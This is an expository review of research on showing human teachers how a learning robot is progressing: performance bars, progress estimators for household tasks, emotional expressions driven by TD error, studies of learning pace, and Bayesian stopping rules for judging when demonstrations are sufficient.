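Trainers in the Tetris study did not have to decide when their agent was ready. Li and colleagues wanted to increase engagement, which they measured by how long people trained and how much feedback they gave. For a care worker teaching a robot between other duties, longer training is a drawback. If we take the final scores at face value, agents trained with the performance bar cleared about a third more lines but took 2.2 times as long to train. That is roughly 40% fewer lines per hour of training.

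Much of that extra training came too late to help much, because the agents on average made all their progress in the first 600 pieces. By 2,800 pieces, everyone without a bar had stopped, but some people in the other groups continued, and the longest run reached about 20,000 pieces. Any advantage from the performance bar must therefore have come mostly from better teaching early on.

The performance bar gives trainers a clue about when to stop, because its bars stop getting taller. The researchers could see this levelling off more easily because they averaged 20 games for each saved policy. A trainer saw one bar per game, and single games vary widely because the pieces come in random order. A display that averaged several test games and marked when the average had stopped rising would be easier to read. A robot could also use expressive movements to show that its learning is slowing. Even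 then, level bars would show only that the current kind of teaching no longer helps. If an agent clears 900 lines per game, its trainer cannot tell from the bars whether it could clear 2,000.

The uncertainty bar is worse than the performance bar for deciding when to stop teaching. Tetris has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible boards, so the agent will keep meeting unfamiliar ones however long the trainer continues. The trainer will always see another tall bar, and can lower it with any key press. In Habibian and colleagues' study, by contrast, a robot asked questions about stacking dishes, and people stopped soon after it was ready because its questions showed them what it would do. The performance bar is at least tied to the goal of the game, but only because Tetris has a built-in score. For most household tasks, someone first has to devise one.

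## Scoring progress on tasks that keep no score

The simplest score for a household task is the number of successful attempts, but it ignores partial progress. In one test from *RARM* (2026), a two-armed robot folds a shirt in three stages, and an attempt that completes only the first counts as a failure. A robot that had mastered only the first stage would score zero, the same as one that had learned nothing. The percentage of the task completed would distinguish the two robots, but a person or a program has to estimate it.

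### People's estimates of completion

In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked people for this estimate, called progress, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared it with an ordinary 0-to-100 rating of the robot's performance. Ideally, progress depends only on the current situation, not on how the robot got there.

In the first online study, 40 people watched a robot arm reach, pour and stir. Half rated progress and half rated performance, ten times per task. Rating took 22 minutes on average for progress and 23 for performance. Neither time nor workload differed significantly between the groups, but with 20 people in each, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

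In the second, two groups of 18 people watched a robot make tea, a six-step task. They saw five versions, and the table shows their average ratings at the end of each.

| What the robot did | Progress | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, but made the tea | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
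| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 |

Only the progress ratings distinguished finished tea from unfinished tea. In the last row, people giving performance ratings apparently judged the robot's latest movements, which looked fine although there was no tea. When the robot stirred without a stirrer, which was useless but harmless, the progress ratings barely changed until it went back for the stirrer. A progress bar based on such ratings would therefore not rise just because the robot was moving.

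However, progress ratings overlook how roughly the robot works. Dropping the cup onto the table lowered the performance rating by about 32 points but did not significantly change the progress rating. If the cup might break, the teacher needs to know that the robot dropped it, as well as the progress percentage.

The percentages are also approximate. The robot that never fetched the stirrer had completed five of the six steps, or 83%, but people rated its progress at 61%. Progress ratings of the same moment had a standard deviation of about 16 points in each of the four flawed versions, compared with 20 to 28 points for performance ratings. Two of the four differences in spread were statistically significant, and the other two narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058 and p = 0.060).

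Yu and colleagues then set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and recruited 40 passers-by who were unfamiliar with robots. Each person used a game controller to steer the arm as it picked up a jar of topping and poured some onto an ice cream. They had up to three minutes to practise and one chance to demonstrate. The robot then replayed the demonstration, pausing ten times for both ratings.

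Of the 40 demonstrations, 34 succeeded, but few took a direct route. Fourteen people shook the jar to test the robot's grip, and 17 poured out a little topping first to check their aim. One person returned the arm to its starting position halfway through and began again, and their progress rating reflected the restart.

Thirty-four people gave ratings, and the researchers excluded two who answered 100 every time. Among the other 32, the average standard deviation was 11.6 points for progress and 25.5 for performance (p < 0.001). Part of this gap follows from the definition of progress, which starts near 0 and ends near 100 in almost any successful attempt. The experimenter also explained both ratings again at every pause. All failed demonstrations ended with a progress rating below 90, while successful ones averaged 98.8. But people rated their own demonstrations, so they already knew whether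 the topping had reached the ice cream.

Yu and colleagues propose progress ratings as a way for teachers to inform the robot, but leave training a robot with these ratings to future work. A robot could also display the ratings as a bar, but a teacher who gave ten ratings for each of five attempts would have to give 50 per session. A program that estimates progress from video would save the teacher this work.

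### Learning the stages of a task

Judging progress is harder than judging success, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. The same image can appear at different stages of a task, and the right progress score may depend on what the robot did earlier. Training a program to judge progress requires videos with a progress label for each frame. The usual shortcut is to label frames by elapsed time, so that frame 30 of 100 counts as 30% complete.

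Labeling progress by elapsed time works for short tasks that always take about the same amount of time. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it fails for folding T-shirts, because some shirts take much longer to flatten than others. The same flat shirt could be labeled anywhere from 20% to 80% complete.

Their model, SARM, learns from stages instead. People watch each demonstration and mark where its stages begin and end. The researchers then calculate the average share of time that each stage takes, and label each frame as follows:

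y = P + α τ

P is the share of the stages already completed, α is the share of the current stage, and τ is how far the video has advanced through that stage, from 0 to 1. Suppose picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening it 40%, folding it 40% and putting it away 10%. Halfway through folding, progress is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, no matter how long this shirt took to flatten.

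SARM consists of two neural networks. The first predicts the current stage from a series of camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The second uses that stage to predict τ. The teacher could therefore see both a stage, such as "folding", and a percentage for every frame.

The researchers trained SARM only on demonstrations without serious mistakes. They added rewound video, in which the robot appears to undo its work, so that SARM would also learn that progress can fall. They then tested SARM with and without this addition. The first test compared its estimates with the stage-based labels on human demonstrations not used in training. The second used 36 attempts by a real robot, and a fixed rule used each progress curve to classify the attempt as a success, partial success or failure.

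| | With rewound video | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on human demonstrations | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Successes recognised | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Partial successes recognised | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Failures recognised | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

A squared error of 0.009 corresponds to a typical error of about 9 percentage points. The version without rewound video did slightly better on human demonstrations but was too optimistic about the robot's own attempts. Testing only on good demonstrations would not have revealed this weakness.

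The score of 35 correct verdicts out of 36 somewhat overstates SARM's accuracy, because the researchers used the same attempts to set the boundary between partial success and failure. When they trained SARM to judge a robot unloading dishes, it got 30 of 36 right. Each version was trained for the task it judged, so these tests do not show how well SARM would judge a task it was not trained on.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained SARM on recordings with labelled mistakes. SARM's progress estimates were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points for handling parcels and 3.5 for scanning and storing medicine bottles, where mistakes were much more common. The paper's own model, which keeps a memory of earlier images, was off by 1.1 and 3.3 points. But the robot recovered from every mistake and completed the task, and mistakes made up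 only about 3% of the labelled bottle frames, so these small averages are weak evidence of accuracy on failed attempts.

### One model for many tasks

A household teacher is unlikely to mark the stages of hundreds of videos. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) present a general model that needs only a video and a written instruction, such as "fold the towel in half". They started from a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on images and text, and trained it further on over a million recordings of robots and people. It learned to make three predictions:

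- **Progress:** how far the task has advanced at each frame, with labels based on elapsed time in successful demonstrations.
- **Success:** whether the task is complete at each frame.
- **Comparison:** which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better.

The comparisons let Robometer learn from failed attempts even if nobody has labelled their progress, because it only has to learn that the successful attempt is better. Robometer also learns from rewound videos and videos of a robot doing the wrong task.

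Robometer gives each frame of a new attempt a progress value between 0 and 1 and a success prediction. It calculates progress by assigning probabilities to ten levels and averaging the levels, weighted by those probabilities. This average can be misleading when two stages of a task look alike. If half the probability is near 0.2 and half is near 0.8, the average is 0.5, which matches neither stage. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the likely value closest to the previous estimate.

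Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new recordings from three universities, some of them showing kinds of robot that were not in its training data. The people who collected them had classed each attempt as failed, suboptimal or successful. The table shows how much higher the final progress score was, on average, for successful attempts than for failed ones.

| What the model learned from | Difference in final score |
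|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.24 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.32 |

With progress labels alone, a bar would end only 8 points higher after a success than after a failure, so a teacher could hardly use it to tell the two apart. Even the full model chose the better of two attempts of different quality only 82.5% of the time.

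In another test, Robometer had to detect failures among 100 attempts at seven tasks in unfamiliar places. Its average F-score was 0.81, but scores for individual tasks ranged from 0.94 for moving a banana to 0.58 for folding a towel. Progress estimates also depended on the wording of the instruction. For a robot making coffee, they stalled or fell when the instruction was brief but rose steadily when it described the steps. A teacher who typed only "make coffee" might think a capable robot was stuck.

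Images are the only sensor data Robometer receives, so it cannot detect a weak grip until the object slips. Liang and colleagues also note that they did not train it to recognise safety-critical situations.

### Why a failed attempt can score well

In successful demonstrations, the task advances as time passes and the arm makes the right movements. An estimator that learns only from these demonstrations can't distinguish progress on the task from elapsed time or arm movement. If a robot tries to stir tea without a stirrer, its arm may move much as it would in a good attempt, so the score can keep rising. *Yuheng* (2026) attributes such overly high scores for stalled or worsening attempts to labels based on elapsed time in expert demonstrations.

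Rewound video is a useful but limited substitute for video of real mistakes. When a clip of a robot placing a cup on a table is played backwards, the robot appears to pick the cup up rather than drop it. Wang and colleagues note that reversed clips may show physically implausible events and may not resemble real errors and recoveries.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures out of successful videos in two other ways. They cut some short and paired others with an instruction the robot had not carried out. Their models score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and people checked the scores used for testing. Without the artificial failures, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. Their larger model was the most accurate of 22 models but was still off by 0.67 points on average, or about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

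*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with human judgement. Human evaluators had scored robots' attempts at the same tasks, and the paper measures how often three estimators ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the evaluators did. Random guessing would agree half the time. The estimators agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for using tools.

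In one of their own videos, a robot is instructed to lift the lid off a bowl without hitting the bowl. The lid hits it, but the estimators' scores keep rising. In another video, nuts spill beside the plate while two of the three scores go up. These mistakes matter to the person who has to clean up, but a model that has mainly learned to follow a task towards its end scores them as progress.

### From one attempt to many

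A robot can turn these estimates of task progress into training progress by attempting the task several times after each teaching session, from the same starting positions, and averaging the final scores. The estimator must also stay the same, because a retrained one might score the same attempt differently. For a robot learning to fold towels, the percentages might look like this:

| Attempt | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 |
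|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 95 |
| 2 | 30 | 65 | 95 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 95 |
| 4 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **70** | **75** |

The robot has become very good at the task from four of the starting positions but fails completely from the fifth, perhaps by pulling the towel off the table along with a glass. The gains from the other four outweigh this failure in the average, so a teacher who saw only the averages would conclude that the robot was still improving, though more slowly. If an optimistic estimator gave the fifth attempt 60 instead of 0, the average would be 87 and the problem would be even harder to see.

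Showing the lowest score beside the average would reveal the 0, but not a failure that the estimator scores too high. It would also miss the accident if a robot knocked over the glass and then folded the towel perfectly, because task completion would still be 100%. The display would have to report such accidents separately, and a rare one may not happen in five attempts.

In their study of shirt-folding robots, Chen and colleagues tested each robot at two points in training, with 12 attempts at each of three tasks. One robot had learned only from demonstrations shorter than two minutes.

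| Successful attempts | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a shirt and placing it on the table | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Folding a flat shirt | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Folding a crumpled shirt | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **All tasks** | **47%** | **53%** |

The overall success rate rose, but the robot folded no crumpled shirts in the later test, down from one in the earlier test. That drop may be due to chance. Even so, a teacher who saw only the overall rate would not know that the robot still could not do the hardest task.

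None of these papers reports showing an estimator's scores to non-expert teachers. The researchers use the scores mainly to train robots, select data and detect failures. Chen and colleagues, for instance, gave more weight to the parts of demonstrations where SARM detected progress. With the same data and amount of training, a robot folded a flat shirt in 10 of 12 attempts when trained with this weighting and in 1 of 12 when trained without it.

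An estimator can therefore be useful for training even if nobody has tested it as a display. The Tetris trainers changed how they taught according to the bar they saw, so errors in an estimated score could affect the teaching too. If the bar rises while the nuts are spilling, a teacher who relies on it may not correct the robot.

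## Showing how fast the robot is learning

A teacher can measure how fast a robot is learning by plotting its scores against the amount of teaching. The slope of this learning curve is the robot's pace. Suppose a robot arm that carries coffee can handle 8 of 20 desk layouts after three demonstrations, 14 after six, 17 after nine, 18 after twelve and 18 after fifteen. Its pace falls from two layouts per demonstration to one, then to a third of a layout, then to zero.

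If the curve had flattened at 20 layouts, the robot would have mastered them all. If it flattened at 18, the teacher may have been repeating familiar layouts, and demonstrating one of the two missing layouts would restart the learning. Or the robot may be unable to represent what matters in those two, like Huang and colleagues' learner that could not use shape, and more demonstrations would not help. The slope also depends on the teacher. The reaching task in Sena and Howard's first experiment was fairly simple for a robot to learn, but the robot's performance depended heavily on how well the teacher understood what the robot had learned from earlier demonstrations.

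### Joy and distress from a learning signal

Some researchers have tried to show the course of learning through a robot's face and posture. Their starting point is a number that many trial-and-error learners already compute, the temporal-difference error (TD error):

TD = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is the part in square brackets in the learning rule for Sophie, the animated cook. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, then subtracts the value the robot had expected.

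Suppose a robot is learning to fetch a drink and expects 2 points from going into the hallway. It gets no reward for arriving there, but finds that the best action from the hallway is worth 4. With γ = 0.7, the error is positive:

TD = 0 + 0.7 × 4 − 2 = +0.8

If the kitchen door is shut and the best action is worth only 1, the error is negative:

TD = 0 + 0.7 × 1 − 2 = −1.3

In *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, Broekens and Chetouani (2021) propose turning these errors into four emotional expressions. To express hope and fear, the robot needs a model of the likely results of its actions, so that it can simulate future steps and compute their errors in advance.

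| Expression | TD error | When it arises | Suggested face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Positive | After an action | Joy |
| Distress | Negative | After an action | Sadness |
| Hope | Positive | In a simulated future | Positive surprise |
| Fear | Negative | In a simulated future | Fear |

The proposal addresses the difficulty of telling when a robot needs correcting. A robot that learns by trial and error sometimes chooses an ineffective action because it is experimenting, and sometimes because it wrongly considers that action the best option. Only the second case calls for a correction, but the two look the same to a teacher. Broekens and Chetouani imagine a new household robot wandering around a bedroom. Its owner assumes it is lost and leads it away. If the robot looked happy in the bedroom and distressed when led away, the owner might realise that it was exploring.

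### Surprise and pace

Broekens and Chetouani suggest that joy and distress show whether the robot is getting better or worse. But the formula computes both from the TD error, so they show only how far an outcome differs from the robot's estimate. If the robot moves its estimate halfway towards the new value each time, repeating the same successful trip to the hallway produces errors of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The robot's joy fades, although it performs the trip equally well each time. Broekens and Chetouani show a similar decline in joy for a simulated agent learning its way through a maze of 100 squares.

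In such a case, the robot's joyful expression fades as its learning curve flattens. But a robot that has never found the goal also has an error of zero, because it predicts no reward and receives none. A blank face, like a flat learning curve, can therefore mean either that the robot has mastered the task or that it has failed completely.

Joy can also appear when there is no progress. Suppose a grasp succeeds half the time by pure chance, and each success earns 1 point. The robot's estimate settles around 0.5, and it keeps showing joy after successes (+0.5) and distress after failures (−0.5) without improving. A robot whose initial estimates are too high learns through disappointments, so it may show distress while its policy improves. A single expression of joy means that something went better than the robot expected. The teacher would still need to compare results over time to judge how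 fast the robot is learning.

Broekens and Chetouani question whether joy is the best signal that learning is going well, and suggest that continued distress might be clearer as frustration. They also leave open how strongly and for how long a robot should show each emotion. They did not evaluate whether the expressions made learning more transparent, as *Unveiling the Learning Curve* notes.

### Tests with human teachers

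In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, Matarese and Sciutti (2020) tested a related design with 23 people and iCub, a humanoid research robot. The robot had to learn to point at a row of five balls in a particular order. Participants used a joystick to give it continuous feedback from −100 to +100.

Everyone taught iCub in two sessions. In one, it only pointed at the balls. In the other, its face reacted to the TD error, and it looked at a ball before pointing at it. When it was unsure, it first moved its hand around in mid-air.

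On average, people began giving feedback halfway through the plain robot's pointing movement, but while the expressive robot was still looking at the ball. They also rated the expressive robot as more capable of feeling joy (p = 0.0001) and pleasure (p = 0.002), and as more likeable (p = 0.037).

In Matarese and Sciutti's study, the earlier feedback shows that people understood from the robot's gaze which ball it was about to choose, and the ratings show that they noticed its emotions and liked it better. Neither result measures whether they knew how much of the sequence the robot had learned, or how quickly. The results therefore support a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher.

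One drawback of the hand movements was that people tended to give negative feedback while the robot hesitated, even when it then chose the right ball, though they gave less than when it chose a wrong one. In a later article on this approach, *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2021) found that movements revealed the robot's internal state better than facial expressions did. Gaze was a good signal of what the robot would do next, but movements meant to show uncertainty sometimes led people to misread the action.

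*The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023) examines whether a robot's simulated emotions affect how people teach it. Sixty-one people each taught a small humanoid robot, NAO, to turn its eyes red, green or blue on request. One group's robot showed no emotions. A second group's robot expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and phrases whenever the TD error was above 0.2 or below −0.2. A third group's robot also gave the reason for its hope or fear, for example by naming the colour it was hoping for.

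The three groups' robots learned equally fast, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they taught. For example, teachers who saw the emotions were no less likely to ask for a colour the robot already knew while it still had others to learn. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people found the robot with emotions more novel than the one without (3.7 compared with 3.2 out of 5).

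With about 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens mainly blame the task. Teachers could easily keep track of three colours without help, and they had no reason to change their teaching when the robot looked afraid of one, because it had to learn all three. Since the teachers chose every colour, they never had occasion to step in and stop the robot. The session ended automatically once the robot's policy had converged, so they didn't have to decide when to stop teaching either.

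Signals unrelated to learning can also make a robot seem to be making progress. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016), 11 people taught a robot the Hokey Pokey dance. After each move, the robot said something like "alright" or "ok" and asked for the next one. Five of them took this as a sign that the robot understood well, until it made mistakes.

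### Fast and slow students

Teachers can also judge a robot's learning pace directly from its successive attempts. In a TU Wien thesis, *Learning from Demonstrations*, Gietl (2025) tested how this pace affects the teacher. In virtual reality, 24 people taught a humanoid robot to place three cubes in a given order. After each demonstration, the robot tried the task.

The learning was simulated. Each valid demonstration raised a hidden proficiency score by 34 percentage points for a fast robot and 11 for a slow one, so the fast robot mastered the task after three demonstrations and the slow one after ten. Before the lesson, the robot drew a rectangle, either perfectly or badly, to suggest how skilled it already was. Each participant taught all four combinations of pace and initial skill, in varying order.

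| Average | Slow robot | Fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations given | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Hidden proficiency when the teacher stopped | 79% | 100% |
| Robot's perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Teacher's confidence in their own teaching (higher is better) | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Motivation to continue (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.9 |

All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). People gave the slow robot more demonstrations, but in 36 of 48 sessions they stopped before it had mastered the task. They were most motivated to continue with the fast robot, although it had nothing left to learn.

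The way the robot showed its progress may explain some of the early stops. It made a different kind of mistake in each third of its learning, so a slow robot repeated the same kind at least three times in a row and seemed not to be improving, even though its hidden score kept rising. One participant thought such robots were "dysfunctional", and another wondered whether the teaching method was at fault. Several tried placing the cubes in a different order or moving more carefully. This made no difference because every valid demonstration counted equally, and the robot only needed more of them.

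The robot's drawing affected what people expected. The robot's learning speed significantly affected people's motivation only when it had drawn badly, and several people said they were pleasantly surprised when such a robot learned fast. Gietl concludes that this surprise raised motivation. However, motivation did not differ significantly between the fast robot that had drawn badly and the fast robot that had drawn well, so the evidence for this explanation comes largely from the interviews.

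In the sessions with slow robots, teachers whose robot reached full proficiency were more motivated (4.7 versus 3.1) and more confident (4.7 versus 2.3) than teachers whose robot did not. Success may have encouraged them, or they may have kept teaching because they were more motivated from the start. Gietl also cites an experiment by Hedlund and colleagues in which the researchers decided in advance whether a robot arm would succeed after a demonstration. When it failed, people trusted both the robot and themselves less.

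In *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, Aliasghari (2021) gave 139 people the experience of teaching a robot. Their opinion of the robot improved as it got better at the task. Large errors damaged trust more than small ones, but even a small error could reduce trust significantly. This contradicts a hypothesis that teachers might ignore small mistakes by a robot they had taught themselves, from Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues' *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots' Errors on Human Teachers' Trust*. A single error may therefore reduce a teacher's trust even when the robot's learning curve is rising.

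### Forecasting the rest of the curve

A teacher deciding whether to continue needs to know how much the next demonstrations will add, so a forecast would be more useful than the robot's pace so far. In an early attempt at such a forecast, Remy and Howard of the Georgia Institute of Technology studied a wheeled robot that learned from people how to follow a wall (*Predicting the Robot Learning Curve based on Properties of Human Interaction*). They wanted to estimate its progress from the teacher's input alone, without a detailed model of the task or the teacher.

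After N examples, the robot has a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Remy and Howard proposed tracking how the rule's errors and entropy change as N grows. If new examples no longer change the rule much, the robot's learning curve is probably flattening. But the rule would also settle if the teacher demonstrated only straight walls, even though the robot had not learned to turn corners. Remy and Howard left the link between their estimate and the robot's performance to future work.

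They considered two common shapes for learning curves, exponential and power-law. The choice matters, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a robot scores 40%, 60% and 70% after its first three sessions. An exponential curve, 80 − 40 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, and a power law, 100 − 60 / n⁰·⁶, both fit these scores closely:

| Session (n) | Exponential forecast | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 69% |
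| 10 | 80% | 85% |
| 20 | 80% | 90% |

If the first curve is right, the teacher should stop after a few more sessions or try another approach, but if the second is right, it is worth continuing to teach. Three scores are not enough to tell which curve is right, and a few more would not reliably settle the question because real scores vary too much from one session to the next.

### Attitudes and the decision to stop

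The evidence shows that a robot's learning pace affects teachers' attitudes, but none of these experiments shows that displaying the pace helps teachers stop at the right time. Gietl varied how fast the robot learned but did not vary whether teachers could see its pace, and first let them stop after the fourth demonstration. The fast robot had already mastered the task by then, so nobody could stop teaching it too early.

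Encouraging feedback can also change how much people teach without showing them when they have taught enough. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) compared feedback on the robot's performance with feedback that also took the teacher's intentions into account. After the first round of positive feedback, 47% of people who received performance feedback alone and 54% of those whose feedback also considered their intentions increased their teaching efforts. By the fifth round, these shares had fallen to 27% and 29%. The performance bar in the Tetris study also made people train for longer, well past the point where their agents had stopped improving.

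A direct test would give two groups the same slow robot, show only one group how fast the robot is learning, and let everyone stop teaching whenever they like. When Gietl's slow robot reached 44%, a display could have shown the teacher that it was gaining 11 points per demonstration and needed about six more demonstrations. Gietl could have calculated both numbers exactly because the learning was simulated, but a real robot would have to estimate them, and an optimistic estimate could lead its teacher to stop too soon.

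## A stopping rule the robot computes from its demonstrations

A robot could decide, instead of the teacher, when to stop by working out whether it has seen enough demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) propose that the robot declare its demonstrations sufficient once it is, for example, 95% confident that its regret is below a threshold the teacher has chosen.

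The robot does not know its true regret, but it can calculate what its regret would be under any objective it considers possible. After each demonstration, it goes through five steps:

1. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and finds the best policy for the most probable objective. This is the policy it would use.
2. It draws a sample of objectives from its belief, so that probable objectives come up more often.
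3. For each sampled objective, it works out how much worse its policy does than the best policy for that objective.
4. It sorts these regrets and picks a high quantile, such as the value that 95% of them do not exceed.
5. If that value is at or below the threshold, it tells the teacher to stop. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

### Regret on a scale from best to random

Doubling all the weights in an objective doubles every regret but changes no decision, so a threshold in raw points would mean little to a teacher. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide regret by the regret of a policy that acts at random:

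Normalised regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

Each V is a policy's average score under the objective in question. The result is 0 for the best policy, 1 for the random one, and above 1 if the robot does worse than random.

In the coffee example, the robot chooses between a direct path across the laptop and a detour, and a random policy takes each path half the time. After the teacher demonstrates one detour, the robot infers that it should probably keep away from the laptop, so it plans a detour too. If the teacher really wants the shortest path, the best score is −1.0, the robot's is −1.7 and the random policy's is −1.35. The robot's normalised regret would be 0.7 / 0.35 = 2.

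| Detours shown | Belief in "keep away from the laptop" | 95% quantile of regret | 99% quantile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0 | 0 |

A teacher who accepts a 5% risk can stop after two detours, and one who accepts only 1% can stop after four. Such a quantile, called value-at-risk in finance, does not show how bad the remaining cases are. After two detours, the 95% quantile would be 0 even if the unlikely objective meant a regret of 200. Brown and Niekum (2017) developed the bound behind this rule in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and suggest conditional value-at-risk, which averages the worst cases, as an alternative.

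### Correcting for a limited number of samples

With only two possible objectives, the robot can read the quantile directly from its belief. Most objectives have weights that can take any value, so the robot has to rely on samples, and a sample may happen to contain too few bad cases. With 100 samples, the plain estimate of the 95% quantile is the 95th value in ascending order. The number of samples that fall below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability that a particular sorted value is high enough:

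P(kth value is above the true quantile) = P(at most k − 1 of the 100 samples fall below it)

| Sorted value | Probability that it is above the true 95% quantile |
|---|---|
| 95th | 38% |
| 97th | 74% |
| 98th | 88% |
| 99th | 96% |

The plain estimate is therefore too low more than half the time, and a bound with 95% confidence needs the 99th value. This confidence covers only chance variation in the sample, while the 95% in "95% quantile" sets how much risk the teacher accepts.

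The main text of Trinh and colleagues' paper gives the index as k = F⁻¹(0.95; n, α), where F⁻¹ is the inverse of the binomial distribution, n is the number of samples and α is the quantile. Here the formula gives 98, which provides only 88% confidence. It appears to be off by one, because the derivation just before it uses k − 1. The algorithm in the appendix gets the correct value, 99, by rounding up a normal approximation of 98.085. An error of one place would hardly matter with thousands of samples.

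The calculation also treats the samples as independent, but the robot generates each new objective by making a small change to the previous one, so consecutive samples are similar. Brown and Niekum kept only every 20th sample to reduce this problem.

### Improvement over a known safe policy

Sometimes the robot already has a policy that is safe but not very good, and the teacher wants to know whether the new one is better. For this case, Trinh and colleagues replace regret with the percentage improvement over the old policy:

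Improvement = (V_robot − V_old) / V_old

The robot now needs a lower bound, so it looks at the worst improvements in its sample. With 100 samples and a 5% risk, it would use the second-lowest value. If that value is a 25% improvement, the robot stops if the threshold is 20% but asks for more demonstrations if the threshold is 40%.

The formula works only if the old policy's score is positive. In the coffee example all scores are negative, so replacing a path that scores −1.7 with a better one that scores −1.0 would give an improvement of −41%. Adding a constant to every score would fix the sign, but the percentage would then depend on the constant.

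### Rival stopping conditions

Trinh and colleagues compared the regret rule with two simpler ones:

- **Unchanged policy:** the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations in a row.
- **Held-out demonstrations:** the robot sets aside some demonstrations, such as every fifth one, and stops when its policy chooses the same action as the teacher in all of them.

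They simulated four tasks. The grid and driving tasks had a limited number of situations, and each demonstration showed one action in one situation. In the other two, landing a spacecraft and steering around lava, positions varied continuously and each demonstration was a whole path. The simulated teacher always acted optimally but chose situations at random. The researchers knew the true objective, so they could check whether regret was below the threshold when the robot reported that it was. They summarised the results as an F-score, as in the study of Simon.

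| Compared with the regret rule | F-score | Demonstrations, grid and driving | Demonstrations, landing and lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | Lower | Fewer (median difference 12%) | More |
| Held-out demonstrations | No significant difference | More | More |

A policy can stop changing simply because the teacher keeps repeating similar examples, such as deliveries across an empty desk. The held-out rule sets aside demonstrations the robot could have learned from, and it requires an exact match with the teacher even where another action would work almost as well.

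The F-score treats stopping too early and too late as equally bad, but stopping too early is worse for a teacher because it leaves them with a robot that makes mistakes, while stopping too late wastes some time. The regret rule also needed a lot of teaching, with the simulated teacher having to demonstrate about two thirds of all situations in the grid and driving tasks.

Much older rules asked for far more. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved that a robot's policy will probably come close to the teacher's performance after m demonstrations, where

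m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε is the regret the teacher will accept, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and γ sets how much later rewards count. With four features, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the formula gives 1,624,056 demonstrations, the number Trinh and colleagues report for a threshold of 0.1. The number is so high because the bound covers every possible weighting of the features, including ones the demonstrations make very unlikely.

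This comparison is not quite fair, because ε is in raw points while the new rule's threshold is normalised. If the best policy scored 5 points more than the random one, a normalised threshold of 0.1 would correspond to ε = 0.5, and the old bound would need about 65,000 demonstrations. That is still far too many for a human teacher, but the old bound doesn't require a model of the teacher's mistakes.

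Brown and Niekum compared the bounds on the same scale in 200 simulated grid worlds. After nine demonstrations, their 95% value-at-risk bound overestimated regret by 0.13 on average, while a later bound of the older type overestimated it by 47.5. The actual regret was no higher than the value-at-risk bound in 98% of cases.

### Asking for the right demonstration

The robot can reach the threshold sooner if it chooses what the teacher demonstrates. In the grid and driving tasks, Trinh and colleagues let it pick the starting situation where its regret had the highest value-at-risk. This reduced the share of situations the teacher had to demonstrate by about 13%, without losing accuracy.

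Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness of this approach. High regret from one starting point may come from a decision much later on the path. A robot that hasn't learned how to pass the laptop might ask the teacher to demonstrate how to leave the coffee machine, because every delivery that starts there could go wrong at the laptop.

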